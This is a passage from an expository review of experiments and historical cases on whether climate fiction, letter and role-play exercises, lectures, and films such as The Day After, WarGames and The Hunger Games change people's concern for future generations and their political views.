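*Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,085 British adults. Some received a story about a character who deliberately acts to protect the environment, as text, audio or animation. Others read either an unrelated story or information adapted from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Everyone could then donate part of their payment to an environmental charity.

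The factual text increased support for climate policies and people's intentions to change their own behaviour more than the written story did. It also made people sadder, guiltier and more disappointed, which suggests that unpleasant feelings about the climate don't necessarily discourage people, at least in the first few minutes. Of the three versions of the story, the animation raised donations the most and left viewers happier and more hopeful. All three versions had the same hopeful plot, so the plot alone cannot explain why the animation did better.

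In an earlier British experiment by Sabherwal and Shreedhar, with 903 people, a written story about someone who takes environmental action strengthened readers' intentions to act but did not increase donations. Other comparisons between stories and facts have given mixed results. In one American experiment with 158 people, a story about a woman reducing her waste led to more recycling and donations than plain information did. In another, with 438 people, stories about the melting Arctic, including one about harm to Santa Claus and his reindeer, seemed to reduce people's intentions to act on climate change.

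Climate fiction may work best when it evokes both hope and fear. *The role of hope and fear in the impact of climate fiction* (Malecki, Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues, 2025) studied readers in India and the United States. According to TriplePundit, the participants were already concerned about the climate and read extracts from a popular novel whose characters have goals that are hard to achieve. Some readers felt both emotions, which can prompt a desire to act. The proposed explanation is that the disasters frighten readers and the characters' efforts then persuade them that something can be done. But readers who want to act just after reading may not do so, and people who already worry about the climate may be the easiest to influence.

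The largest recent test used true stories. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of encouraging people to press for climate action, in a sample of 31,324 Americans. One group read short accounts meant to make them angry, such as one about a celebrity who criticised plastic bags while travelling by private jet. They also read hopeful ones, such as one about citizens whose protests led to a ban on low-quality fuel. The control group watched a video about tying knots.

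The table's second column is for a task that contained no story as such. People were told that collective action works and how good it can feel, and were asked to remember or imagine making friends through it.

| Effect compared with the control group (d) | Stories of hope and anger | Message about collective action |
|---|---|---|
| Raising public awareness | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Political advocacy | 0.03 | 0.14 |
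| Financial advocacy | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Changes in lifestyle | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The stories encouraged financial support about as well as the message did, but had no detectable effect on lifestyle or on political advocacy as a whole. Writing a letter to a child who will be 30 in 2055 also increased political advocacy more than the stories did. In the study's supplement, Goldwert and Vlasceanu report that people who read the stories were somewhat more likely than the control group to write to a government representative in support of climate action (about 38% compared with 34%). But part of that difference may come from who stayed to the end, since about 75% of those assigned to the stories completed the main questions, compared with 61% of the control group.

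Because everyone in the story group read both kinds of account, the experiment can't separate the effects of hope from those of anger. The success of the other message suggests that people may most need a reason to think their own efforts would count. A novelist can give readers that reason by showing characters who campaign, vote or organise, and a few of the novels in the 2018 survey describe political responses in detail.

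## Imagining future people: letters, role-play and thought experiments

Few of the experiments with stories asked people how much future generations matter to them. Some psychologists have measured that concern directly, often with a thousand participants or more, but they used short imaginative exercises, letters and philosophical arguments instead of full stories. Their results show how much a few minutes of thinking about the future can change people's concern for future generations. These results are only indirect evidence about the effects of novels and films, which last longer and usually leave the audience to draw its own conclusions.

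### Why future suffering moves people less

People tend to feel less for someone who will suffer in the future than for someone who is suffering now. Coleman and DeSteno (2024), in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, told 399 Americans about Mary, who trips on her daily jog and breaks her ankle. Half read that the accident happened in 2022, the year of the experiment, and half that it happened in 2047. Those who read about 2047 were less distressed (d = 0.23). The result was similar among 672 people who read that Mary starts wheezing on a walk (d = 0.28).

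Participants in both experiments also estimated how much pain Mary was in, and gave slightly lower estimates for the future (d of about 0.15). Neither difference was statistically significant, though the two combined would be (p ≈ 0.02). Coleman and DeSteno found no difference in another experiment that asked only about pain. People seem to accept that a broken ankle will hurt about as much in 2047 as it does today, but they care less about it.

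The gap had a small effect on donations. In a third experiment, 2,448 people could give any part of $20 to the Clean Air Task Force, a charity that works to reduce air pollution. The researchers carried out five of these people's decisions. People who read that the charity helps those living today gave $10.50 on average, and people who read that it helps those living in 200 years gave $9.89, about 6% less. Coleman and DeSteno attribute the difference to lower empathy for future people. But participants rated their empathy after deciding how much to give, so some may have adjusted the rating to fit the donation.

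People felt less for the future Mary than for the present one, but reading about her made them value future generations more. In the wheezing experiment, participants rated their agreement that the lives of people born 25, 50 and 100 years from now should count equally with lives today. Those who read about Mary in 2048 averaged 4.33 on a seven-point scale, against 3.81 for those who read about her in the present (d = 0.32). In a replication that added a group who read about nobody, the difference arose because the future Mary raised concern, not because the present Mary lowered it.

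This may be the most encouraging result in the field for storytellers, because concern spread from one invented person to future people in general. However, participants answered the question immediately after reading a scenario set in 2048, which may simply have brought the future to mind. The British researchers who used a story about a monkey found in their first experiment that concern did not spread to animals in general.

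Participants still favoured people in the present. They also chose between treating three people now and 300 people in 50 years, on a scale from 1 (definitely the three) to 7 (definitely the 300). The average answer was 3.20, which leans towards the three. Reading about the future Mary moved people about two-thirds of a point towards the 300, but not enough to make them prefer the larger group.

Some of them may have doubted that help planned now would reach anyone in 50 years. Law (2024) studied such doubts by asking 246 Americans to choose repeatedly between saving one life today for certain and saving ten future lives with a probability between 0 and 100%. A 10% chance of saving ten people saves one life on average, so anyone who valued all lives equally and did not mind risk would choose the ten at any higher probability. Participants required a higher probability the further in the future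 the ten people lived, from 100 to 100,000 years. Picturing future people more clearly does not remove this uncertainty, but a novelist can hide it by describing one possible future as if it had already happened.

### Does vivid imagining close the gap?

Coleman and DeSteno suspected that people feel less for future sufferers partly because they picture them less clearly. In their last experiment, 1,179 people read about Mary's breathing trouble, set either in the present or 200 years from now. A third group read the future version and then had to imagine the scene for 30 seconds in as much detail as possible, including Mary's facial expression and the sounds she made. This group felt about as much empathy as those who read about the present.

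Vivid imagining therefore raised empathy for a future person to the usual level for a present one. We can't conclude that it closes the gap, because no group vividly imagined Mary in the present. Such a group might have felt even more empathy, and the gap might have been as wide as before. This would matter outside the laboratory, where a film about the future competes with equally vivid films and news reports about people alive now. Participants may also have inferred from the instructions that the researchers hoped for sympathy. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra empathy would have led to larger gifts, because nobody could donate.

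In *The empathy gap that is imperilling future generations*, Coleman advises film-makers and authors to show relatable characters facing future problems in vivid detail. Nautilus' *Yes, We Can Care About People Who Don't Exist Yet* (2024) similarly connects the finding to novels, films and video games. The advice is sensible but goes beyond the experiment, because picturing a face for 30 seconds when instructed to is different from being absorbed in a plot.

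### Broken glass and an imaginary committee

In *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) tested two exercises about future people in general, in three experiments with 8,775 participants. They adapted the first from the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Participants imagine dropping a water bottle that shatters on a forest path, then hearing a child coming the same way. They say whether they would pick up the pieces, and why. They then read that it makes no difference whether the child would be cut in a week, a decade or a century, because "Harm is harm, whenever it occurs." After reading three principles, including that future lives are worth as much as ours, they write about what they can do today for people who will live later.

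In the second exercise, participants imagine that they head a Future Generations Committee, set up under a new American law to protect the quality of future lives. They read the same three principles and write a short speech. The control group answered the questions without doing an exercise.

The first experiment, with 1,582 Americans, used a version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale whose thirty entities, unlike the original's, include people living 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 years from now. The broken-glass exercise raised concern for these people by d = 0.25, and the committee exercise raised it by d = 0.24.

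This scale requires no trade-offs, because a participant can put every entity in the inner circle. In the second experiment, 1,588 Americans instead had to divide 100 points of moral concern among groups, so giving more to one meant giving less to another.

| Average points | No exercise | Committee | Broken glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and acquaintances | 65.9 | 61.4 | 62.8 |
| Strangers and people in need | 10.7 | 11.1 | 10.7 |
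| Animals and plants | 14.6 | 16.4 | 15.8 |
| Future generations and non-living things | 8.8 | 11.2 | 10.7 |

The last row is the remainder of the 100 points, including any given to non-living things such as a rock, which presumably got few. Future generations gained roughly two points, which is a small effect (d = 0.22 for the committee and 0.16 for the broken glass). Even after the exercises, participants gave about 11 points to all future generations combined and more than 60 to their own families, friends and acquaintances.

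Law and colleagues conclude that participants shifted concern from people close to them towards future generations. The points came from family, friends and acquaintances, who lost 4.5 in the committee group and 3.1 in the broken-glass group. But only half to two-thirds of these points went to future generations. Most of the rest went to animals and plants, although that gain was not statistically significant.

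Strangers and people in need lost no points, which is relevant to the common criticism that longtermist concern for the far future comes at the expense of people who need help now. Law and colleagues suggest that participants were reluctant to take points from groups they saw as vulnerable. A simpler possibility is that participants had given most of their points to people close to them, so there was more to take from that share. If the committee group had cut every present group's share by the same proportion, strangers and people in need would have lost only about 0.7 points, and the experiment was too small to reliably distinguish such a loss from none.

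### The same exercise in five countries

The third experiment repeated the broken-glass exercise and the 100 points with about 5,600 people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The average for future generations rose by one point, from about ten (d = 0.11). The increase was statistically significant in three of the five countries. Family, friends and acquaintances lost 1.9 points, animals and plants gained 0.8, and strangers and people in need stayed about the same.

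The exercise had a much larger effect (d = 0.28) on a questionnaire about future generations alone, in which participants rated statements such as one saying that we should reduce the risk of human extinction. Agreement rose by six points out of 100. People evidently find it easier to agree that future generations matter than to give them a larger share of a fixed total, though dividing a fixed total is closer to what voters and donors do.

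Differences between countries are hard to interpret. Everyone answered in English, and Law and colleagues found signs that people in different countries understood the questionnaire somewhat differently. The researchers also recruited only 521 people in Argentina, far short of their target of 1,400, so a non-significant result there means little. The experiment is good evidence that the exercise has a small effect outside the United States, but not that the effect is the same everywhere.

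### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Many people appear to have given up on the committee exercise. Although assignment was random, the committee group ended up with 24% fewer people than the control group in the first experiment and 31% fewer in the second. Law and colleagues think the task may have been too demanding. People who were willing to write a speech on behalf of future generations probably cared more about them to begin with.

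As an invented example, suppose that a quarter of the committee group dropped out, and that they would have scored half a standard deviation lower than those who stayed. The remaining group's average would then be too high by about 0.12 standard deviations, half of the measured effect, even if the exercise had changed nobody's mind.

Dropout could also explain why the committee group in the first experiment expressed more concern for present-day outsiders and marginalised groups (d = 0.21). If less compassionate people were more likely to abandon the speech, those who remained would have scored higher on concern for both these groups and future people. Law and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that concern for future people can extend to others. The broken-glass group lost few people, so its results are more reliable.

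In both exercises, the control group had no task, which is a problem. Participants who had just read that future people matter were then asked how much future people matter, and some may have repeated what they had read or tried to please the researchers. If the control group had written about some other moral duty, the comparison would have shown how much of the effect came from the subject. Even then, we would not know which part of the exercise worked, since participants imagined a scene, read arguments and wrote about their own plans. If the arguments caused most of the effect, we can learn little about stories from these results.

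Law, Syropoulos and colleagues later used a version of the broken-glass exercise in *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, which measured how far into the future people's concern extends. The title refers to a Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) principle that people should consider how each decision will affect the seventh generation after them. About a thousand Americans rated their concern for each of the next 50 generations. Concern extended about 250 years in the control group and about 1,000 years in the group that did the exercise.

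The average rise in concern was more modest than this shift suggests (d = 0.34). A small rise can move the cut-off by centuries if concern falls only slightly from one distant generation to the next. The exercise also increased concern for people alive today. As with the stories about monkeys and lizards, some participants may just have been in the mood to agree with compassionate statements.

### A lecture, a book extract and donations

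Some researchers have tested arguments directly, without an imagined scene. In *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) gave Americans either four pages of MacAskill's book or the first ten minutes of one of his recorded lectures. Control participants filled in a personality questionnaire in the first two experiments and watched part of an Oxford philosophy lecture on another subject in the third.

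| Outcome (d, compared with the control group) | Book extract | Lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist beliefs, first experiment (1,033 people) | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Support for legal reform, first experiment | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Longtermist beliefs, second experiment (969 people) | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Donations, second experiment | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Longtermist beliefs, third experiment (844 people) | Not tested | 0.23 |
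| Effort for a charity, third experiment | Not tested | 0.01 |

The lecture changed beliefs in all three experiments, including the one in which the control group also watched a philosophy lecture, so just watching a lecture can't explain the change. An argument can apparently shift what people say about future generations roughly as much as the imagined scene did. The lecture also increased support for laws to protect people living 1,000 or more years from now. It had no clear effect on support for protecting people living 100 years from now (d = 0.13), whom today's laws are much more likely to affect.

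In the second experiment, participants decided how much of $10 they would give to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that aims to safeguard humanity's future. Both the book extract and the lecture increased donations. But only one participant, chosen at random, would receive the $10, so keeping all of it was worth about one cent on average. People may be less generous with $10 of their own. The book group gave more even though its beliefs had not clearly changed. This time its members had also written a reflection on the extract, and some may have wanted to act in line with it.

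In the third experiment, participants could earn small sums for the same charity by searching up to 15 pages of numbers for particular combinations. They could not keep the money. People who had seen the lecture and people who had not both completed about 3.4 pages on average, and the result rules out an effect much larger than d = 0.14. People with stronger longtermist beliefs completed more pages, and Syropoulos and colleagues infer that the lecture increased effort indirectly by changing beliefs. But the correlation may mean only that people who already cared about the future were also more willing to work for charity.

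In a separate paper on climate change, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) report that an exercise designed to increase people's sense of responsibility for future generations also increased donations to an environmental charity. Anthropocene's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024) describes a study in which thinking about future generations made women, but not men, more willing to make sacrifices for them. Differences between subgroups are often due to chance, so this one needs replication before campaigners rely on it.

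### What people think is bad about extinction

People who care about future generations may still not think of them when they judge a catastrophe. If a disaster kills nearly everyone, the survivors may rebuild, and generations of their descendants could follow for thousands of years. Extinction would prevent those descendants from ever existing. Anyone who thinks their existence matters greatly should regard extinction as far worse than near-extinction, even though it causes only slightly more immediate deaths.

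In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people from the British and American public and British student populations about extinction. Participants thought that we need to prevent human extinction, but did not generally think it would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. More people judged extinction to be uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species, possibly because they thought first about the species disappearing rather than about the individual victims, who number in the billions in the human case.

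People who gave these answers may still care a great deal about whoever is alive in 2300, while believing that no one would lose anything if nobody were alive then. Philosophers disagree about whether it is bad for possible people never to exist. Law and colleagues asked about people who will live in the future, not about whether there should be any.

Novels need characters. A writer can arouse sympathy for future people who exist by showing survivors in a ruined world, but a world without people has no characters to sympathize with. A story about survivors might even make near-extinction seem worse than extinction, because near-extinction leaves people alive to suffer. No experiment seems to have tested this.

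### Letters to and from the future

Letters are closer to stories than the other exercises, because they connect particular people at particular times. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of a letter exercise, and compared 11 exercises among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One group thought of a child under five and imagined that in about 2055 the child, now 30 and with a family, would find a letter written in 2022. Participants then wrote this letter, describing what they had done and still wanted to do to leave a habitable planet, and how they hoped future generations would remember them. The control group read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

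Writing the letter raised support for climate policies by 2.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than any other exercise. It also raised support among many people who doubted climate change, on whom most of the other exercises had little effect. Another exercise, in which participants wrote to their present selves as their future selves in 2030, also increased policy support. Imagining oneself a few years from now may therefore have some of the same effect as imagining a child decades from now.

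None of the 11 exercises increased effort. Participants could have up to eight real trees planted, one for each page of numbers they searched. People who had written to a child planted fewer trees than the control group. Vlasceanu and colleagues think that longer exercises used up time that participants would otherwise have spent on the trees. When they adjusted for the length of each exercise, five of the 11 showed a positive effect, but the letter to a child did not. About half of all participants planted all eight trees, which left limited room for improvement.

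The result on effort is discouraging, but it concerns one tedious task at the end of a survey. In the American megastudy of climate advocacy, the same kind of letter did increase political advocacy. People who have just described themselves as protectors of the planet may be more willing to contact a politician than to search for numbers. We also can't infer much about empathy for future people from the letter's success, because participants wrote mostly about their own actions and reputations, which gave them a chance to present themselves well that novel readers don't have.

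Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual report on climate change, an AI-written letter from an unnamed future person, or an AI-written letter presented as coming from their own future child. Both kinds of letter increased empathic concern for future generations, but neither detectably affected support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity.

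The letter experiment by Powdthavee and colleagues seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a story about future people, since the reader hears from an invented person living in the future. Readers felt more but didn't act more, as Suzanne Keen would expect. The results don't contradict the 63-country experiment, because Powdthavee and colleagues compared the letters with a climate report, which may itself have increased policy support. If the three groups were about equal in size, the letter experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.17 or more. The 63-country experiment's 2.6-point effect would be smaller than that if the standard deviation was around 20 points.

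### Missing tests: a later measurement and a full story

No published experiment seems to have measured whether any of these exercises still affects concern for future generations a week or a month later. Law et al. and Syropoulos et al. both leave this question to future research. Psychologists have tracked people's existing concern for future generations over 12 months, but this can't show whether a change produced by a ten-minute exercise lasts. The climate stories whose effects had faded within a month were longer than most of these exercises, which is a reason to expect their effects to fade too.

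No one seems to have tested whether a full story about future people makes readers care more about future generations in general, either. The experiment with two climate stories measured how much harm readers expected future generations to suffer, not how much readers cared about them.

A good test would randomly assign people to read a story set in 2300, an equally vivid story about similar people today, or an argument for caring about future generations. Everyone would divide 100 points of concern right after reading and again a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as the one in the five-country experiment (d = 0.11), researchers would need about 1,300 people in each group at the final measurement.

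## The Day After and public fear of nuclear war

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Advocates of films about catastrophe, including people who want a similar film about AI, cite it more than any other. Months of publicity gave researchers time to prepare, and dozens of teams studied its effects. Several questioned people before and after the broadcast. Few other stories about a long-term risk have reached so much of a country while researchers were studying their effects.

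### The broadcast and the publicity

About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, in 46% of American homes with a television, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). The film follows a farming family preparing for a wedding, a doctor, and an airman from a missile silo. After the nuclear attack, most of them die of radiation sickness or violence. The characters express no political views, and viewers never learn which side fired first.

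The film's makers called it apolitical, but its director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". An official in Reagan's administration had said that people could survive a nuclear war in ditches covered with doors and earth. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, which would stop both superpowers from adding to their arsenals, saw the film as free advertising. They organised viewing parties and handed out discussion guides. Members of one group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the day of the broadcast. The televangelist Jerry Falwell demanded equal airtime for supporters of nuclear deterrence.

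Immediately after the film, ABC showed a 90-minute discussion. Secretary of State George Shultz said the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable and that American policy already rested on that view. Henry Kissinger, the astronomer Carl Sagan, the writer Elie Wiesel and others then debated it and took questions from a studio audience. Helplines for distressed viewers received few calls, although many commentators had expected panic.

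### More thought and more fear

The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the research three years later in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). She concludes that the film mainly affected how much nuclear war was on people's minds. People consistently said they spent more time thinking about it after the broadcast, but this faded within several weeks.

Feldman and Sigelman, whose study Fiske summarises, found that viewers were also more pessimistic about food, shelter, medical care and the chances of rebuilding the country after a nuclear war. Some viewers became more worried, especially those with less education. In another study that Fiske reviews, the emotional effects lasted at least a couple of weeks.

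The film's effect on priorities is less clear. Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 afterwards. Watching the film made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a primary concern. But when comparing nuclear war with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad, viewers gave it no more importance than other people did. However, the survey was small. Even if everyone interviewed afterwards had watched the film, the survey could reliably have detected only an effect of about d = 0.35 or more.

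Fear did not clearly make people think that war was more likely, either. Adams and colleagues (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, telephoned 510 people across the country before the broadcast and 418 after it, all on the same evening, and found no change in how likely respondents thought nuclear war was. Fiske reaches the same conclusion from the wider literature. But Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards, and report that these estimates did change. The longer trend shows little sign of a lasting rise. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, finds that Americans' expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film appeared.

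### Why policy views stayed the same

Fiske cites more than a dozen reports on whether *The Day After* changed people's views on nuclear policy. The researchers questioned national, local and classroom samples from minutes to months after the broadcast, and none found an effect. Adams and colleagues' survey had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about eight percentage points in support for a nuclear freeze, so it could have missed a change of three or four points. The studies are much less likely to have all missed a large change.

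Support for a mutual freeze was already about 77%, which left limited room for it to rise. The film's argument was also incomplete. Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, gave 370 students a questionnaire eight days before the film and again ten days after it. Those who watched became more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects, but their attitudes to arms control did not change. Nelson and Slem point out that these attitudes also depend on beliefs the film did not address, such as whether the Soviet Union wanted arms control and whether America needed more weapons than the Soviets.

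People who agree that nuclear war would be terrible can still disagree about how to prevent it. A television news programme followed two politically active families, one for the freeze and one for deterrence. The pro-freeze family thought the film would shake people out of complacency, while the other family called it propaganda meant to stop Americans from defending themselves.

Adams and colleagues did find one political change, which favoured Reagan. They asked whether nuclear war was more likely under Reagan or under Walter Mondale, a Democratic presidential candidate. The share who would not single out either man rose from nearly 47% before the film to 58% after it, mainly because fewer people named Reagan. A difference this large would arise by chance in only about one in a thousand surveys. The published version, *Before and after the day after* (1986), calls this a "rally-round-the-flag"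 effect. Shultz's appearance may have contributed, since some people answered after he had begun defending the administration on air.

### What people did

Most viewers took no political action. Overpeck reports that the White House switchboard needed a day to count its calls and that ABC received about 1,000, or one for every 100,000 viewers. Fiske found no flood of calls or letters to the government or the media. People did call an antinuclear telephone line and contact groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, but mostly to ask for information.

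Intentions changed more than behaviour. In Schofield and Pavelchak's survey, people were more likely to say that they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. But they also felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war, less likely to survive one, and less desire to survive one. Other studies found no change in people's sense of political influence, so the film may not have made them feel powerless. If it did, that would have worked against the campaigners, because according to Fiske, antinuclear activists differ from other people mainly in thinking about nuclear war often and in believing that citizens can prevent it. The film and its publicity encouraged people to think about nuclear war but did little to convince them that they could prevent it.

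### Separating the film from the publicity

People chose whether to watch *The Day After*, as they did with *The Day After Tomorrow*. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut thesis, found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch. It found no effect of watching. Schofield and Pavelchak removed much of the bias from this self-selection by questioning the same people before as well as after the film.

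Comparing viewers before and after the film does not separate its effect from that of the publicity. Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found occurred in the whole sample, including people who had not seen the film. Suppose, for example, that everyone thinks about nuclear war twice a week at first. After the broadcast, viewers think about it five times a week and non-viewers four times. Viewers show an increase of three, but non-viewers show an increase of two, so only one of the three can be attributed to the film. The other two come from news coverage, conversations and whatever else happened that month.

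A campaigner who expects a new film to cause as much controversy as *The Day After* could hope for something like the larger figure, while a film released quietly on a streaming service might achieve only the smaller. Even the larger figure could be too low, because magazines and campaigners had been discussing *The Day After* for weeks before most researchers asked their first questions. Sagan had also published his warning about nuclear winter, a global cooling caused by smoke and dust, three weeks before the broadcast.

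Non-viewers' attitudes can also change in ways that make a film look more effective than it was. Steyaert and colleagues (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, found that students who had watched felt more negative about nuclear weapons, while those who had not watched became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. They suggest that the public debate made non-viewers think about nuclear war without having seen the film's off-putting images. But only 63 students answered the questionnaire both before and after the film, and most other studies did not find this pattern.

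The studies also ended too soon to show whether the film had a lasting effect on concern. None seems to have followed people for a year or asked how much they cared about future generations. The next presidential election was almost a year away when the film aired, and nuclear war lost prominence for most people within weeks.

### Reagan's response to *The Day After*

Even if *The Day After* left public opinion unchanged, it could still have mattered by influencing the president. JoBlo's *Did 1983's The Day After prevent a nuclear war?* quotes Meyer as saying that the film changed Reagan's mind and ultimately led to the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

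Reagan watched a tape of The Day After at Camp David more than a month before the broadcast. In his diary entry for 10 October 1983, he called the film "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". But he concluded that America had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". Two days before the broadcast, he wrote that the film was "anti-nuke" propaganda and that the administration would "take it over" and present it as an argument for its existing policy. The film evidently moved him, but at the time he interpreted it much as the pro-deterrence family did.

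David Craig, a media scholar who wrote a book about the film, makes a more careful case than Meyer in a 2023 article also titled *The Day After*. He argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led Reagan to drop his hostile language towards the Soviet Union by early 1984 and pursue diplomacy. The timing is consistent with the film having influenced Reagan, but it fits other causes equally well. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and a NATO exercise had alarmed Moscow. Craig also says Reagan already privately wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, so the film can't have converted him to that view.

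Craig's best evidence is a briefing on America's plans for nuclear war, which Reagan said in his 1990 memoir resembled the film in several ways. In his diary entry for 18 November, Reagan called the briefing "most sobering" but did not compare it with the film. The memoir was published after the treaty and is weaker evidence of what he thought in 1983. He also wrote in the diary entry that military leaders had been working on the plan for two years, in response to a request he made in October 1981, so his interest in the subject came before the film.

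Overpeck sees no immediate effect of The Day After on foreign policy, and the United States went ahead with deploying new missiles in Europe. Reagan did speed up research into his proposed missile defence system, which he considered the best hope of preventing a war. If the film contributed to that decision, it helped a programme that many freeze campaigners opposed.

The treaty came four years later, under a new Soviet leader, and historians disagree about its causes. In *Apocalypse Now — and Then*, a review of Craig's book, the former arms control negotiator Lauder gives much of the credit to NATO's strategy of deploying missiles while offering to negotiate. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, rejects the popular explanation that the American arms build-up brought about disarmament, and notes that former Soviet leaders denied being intimidated by it. Lauder quotes Craig as accepting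 that the film did not "singularly" change Reagan's mind. It may have given Reagan a more vivid picture of a danger he already feared, but the documents do not show that he would have acted differently without it.

### Reagan's response to *WarGames*

There is better evidence that a different film, *WarGames*, influenced policy. In the film, released in June 1983, a teenager breaks into a military computer, mistakes it for a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it at Camp David on its opening weekend. The journalist Fred Kaplan reported in 2016 that Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and said, "the problem is much worse than you think." Memos and studies followed, and 15 months later Reagan signed NSDD-145,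 a classified directive on computer security.

New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls *WarGames* one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. Only a few steps led from the film to the policy, and each concerned computer security. Reagan also seems to have had no settled opinion about computer security, whereas he had held strong views on nuclear weapons for years.

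But Reagan's question does not explain the directive's contents. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a document collection from the privacy organisation EPIC, includes a memo by an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects the government's own. He wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive, which made the NSA's director responsible for the security of all American information systems. Congress later limited the NSA's role in civilian computing.

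Both accounts may be true. Reagan's question could have given officials a chance to pursue something they already wanted. Experts had been worried for years, and Kaplan says one of them, Willis Ware, had advised the film's writers. The government might therefore have adopted a similar policy without *WarGames*, though probably later.

### Reaching millions and reaching a few

A film's effect on a leader does not need to last long to change policy. Reagan asked about *WarGames* within days, and once officials had begun work, the policy no longer depended on how he felt about the film. To change policy through voters, a film has to keep them worried until they can vote and make them care more about the issue than about jobs or prices. *The Day After* reached an enormous audience but does not seem to have done either.

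However, campaigners can't easily plan to influence a leader. Reagan watched many films, including *Robin Hood* on the day of the broadcast, and people remember the few that seem to have affected policy. Researchers can survey a thousand viewers, but they can't observe what the same president would have done without the film. Campaigners also have little control over the result, which depends on what the leader already believes and which proposals officials have ready.

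A large audience can matter to leaders even if its opinions do not change. The White House expected millions of people to watch *The Day After*, so it planned a response and sent the Secretary of State to defend its policy on air. GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) reports Craig's view that the film reached more people than news programmes about the arms race did. That reach gave both freeze campaigners and the administration a national hearing.

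## Science fiction films and what viewers conclude about politics and robots

Nicholas Meyer hoped that *The Day After* would turn Americans against Ronald Reagan's nuclear policy, but after the broadcast fewer people said that nuclear war was more likely under Reagan. A story can change people's minds in ways its makers did not intend or the evidence does not support. Science fiction films carry this risk because their writers invent both the danger and the characters' response to it. Researchers have studied whether such films lead viewers to conclude that violence against an unjust government is acceptable, or that intelligent machines are dangerous.

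### *The Hunger Games* and political violence

A dystopia is an imagined society that has gone terribly wrong. In Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games*, the government of a future North America forces children from poor districts to kill one another on television, until a girl inspires a revolt. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) tested whether such stories make people more accepting of political violence.

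The first experiment included 272 American adults recruited online. One group read the opening of *The Hunger Games* and watched about 18 minutes of scenes from the films, ending with rebels bombing a government dam. A second group did the same with *Divergent*, another series about a girl who fights an oppressive government. The control group read and watched nothing. The second experiment included about 400 students from 28 colleges, and the third included 293 students at one university. Participants in all three experiments rated how justified various actions are against a government that people see as unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

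| Experiment | Comparison | Violent protest | Armed rebellion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *The Hunger Games* and no story | 20 and 12 | 22 and 13 |
| 1 | *Divergent* and no story | 18 and 12 | 24 and 13 |
| 2 | *The Hunger Games* and no story | 31 and 24 | 31 and 22 |
| 3 | *The Hunger Games* and no story | 30 and 25 | 29 and 24 |
| 3 | *The Hunger Games* and news of real protests | 30 and 23 | 29 and 23 |

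Across the three experiments, *The Hunger Games* raised approval of armed rebellion from 20 to 27 and of violent protest from 21 to 27. Judging by the published standard errors, these effects are around d = 0.3. Approval of damaging property also rose by six points. Approval of civil disobedience was already at 74 and did not change. Even after watching the clips, the average participant rated violence much closer to "never" than to "always".

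The first experiment is the most convincing. In the second, the *Hunger Games* group had only 104 people, while the control group had 166. If the groups started out about equal, many people must have quit during the clips, and those who stayed may have liked stories about rebellion more. The third experiment had nearly equal groups, but neither of its differences from the control group was statistically significant. With fewer than 80 usable answers per group, it could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.4 or larger. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which check for a change only in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach.

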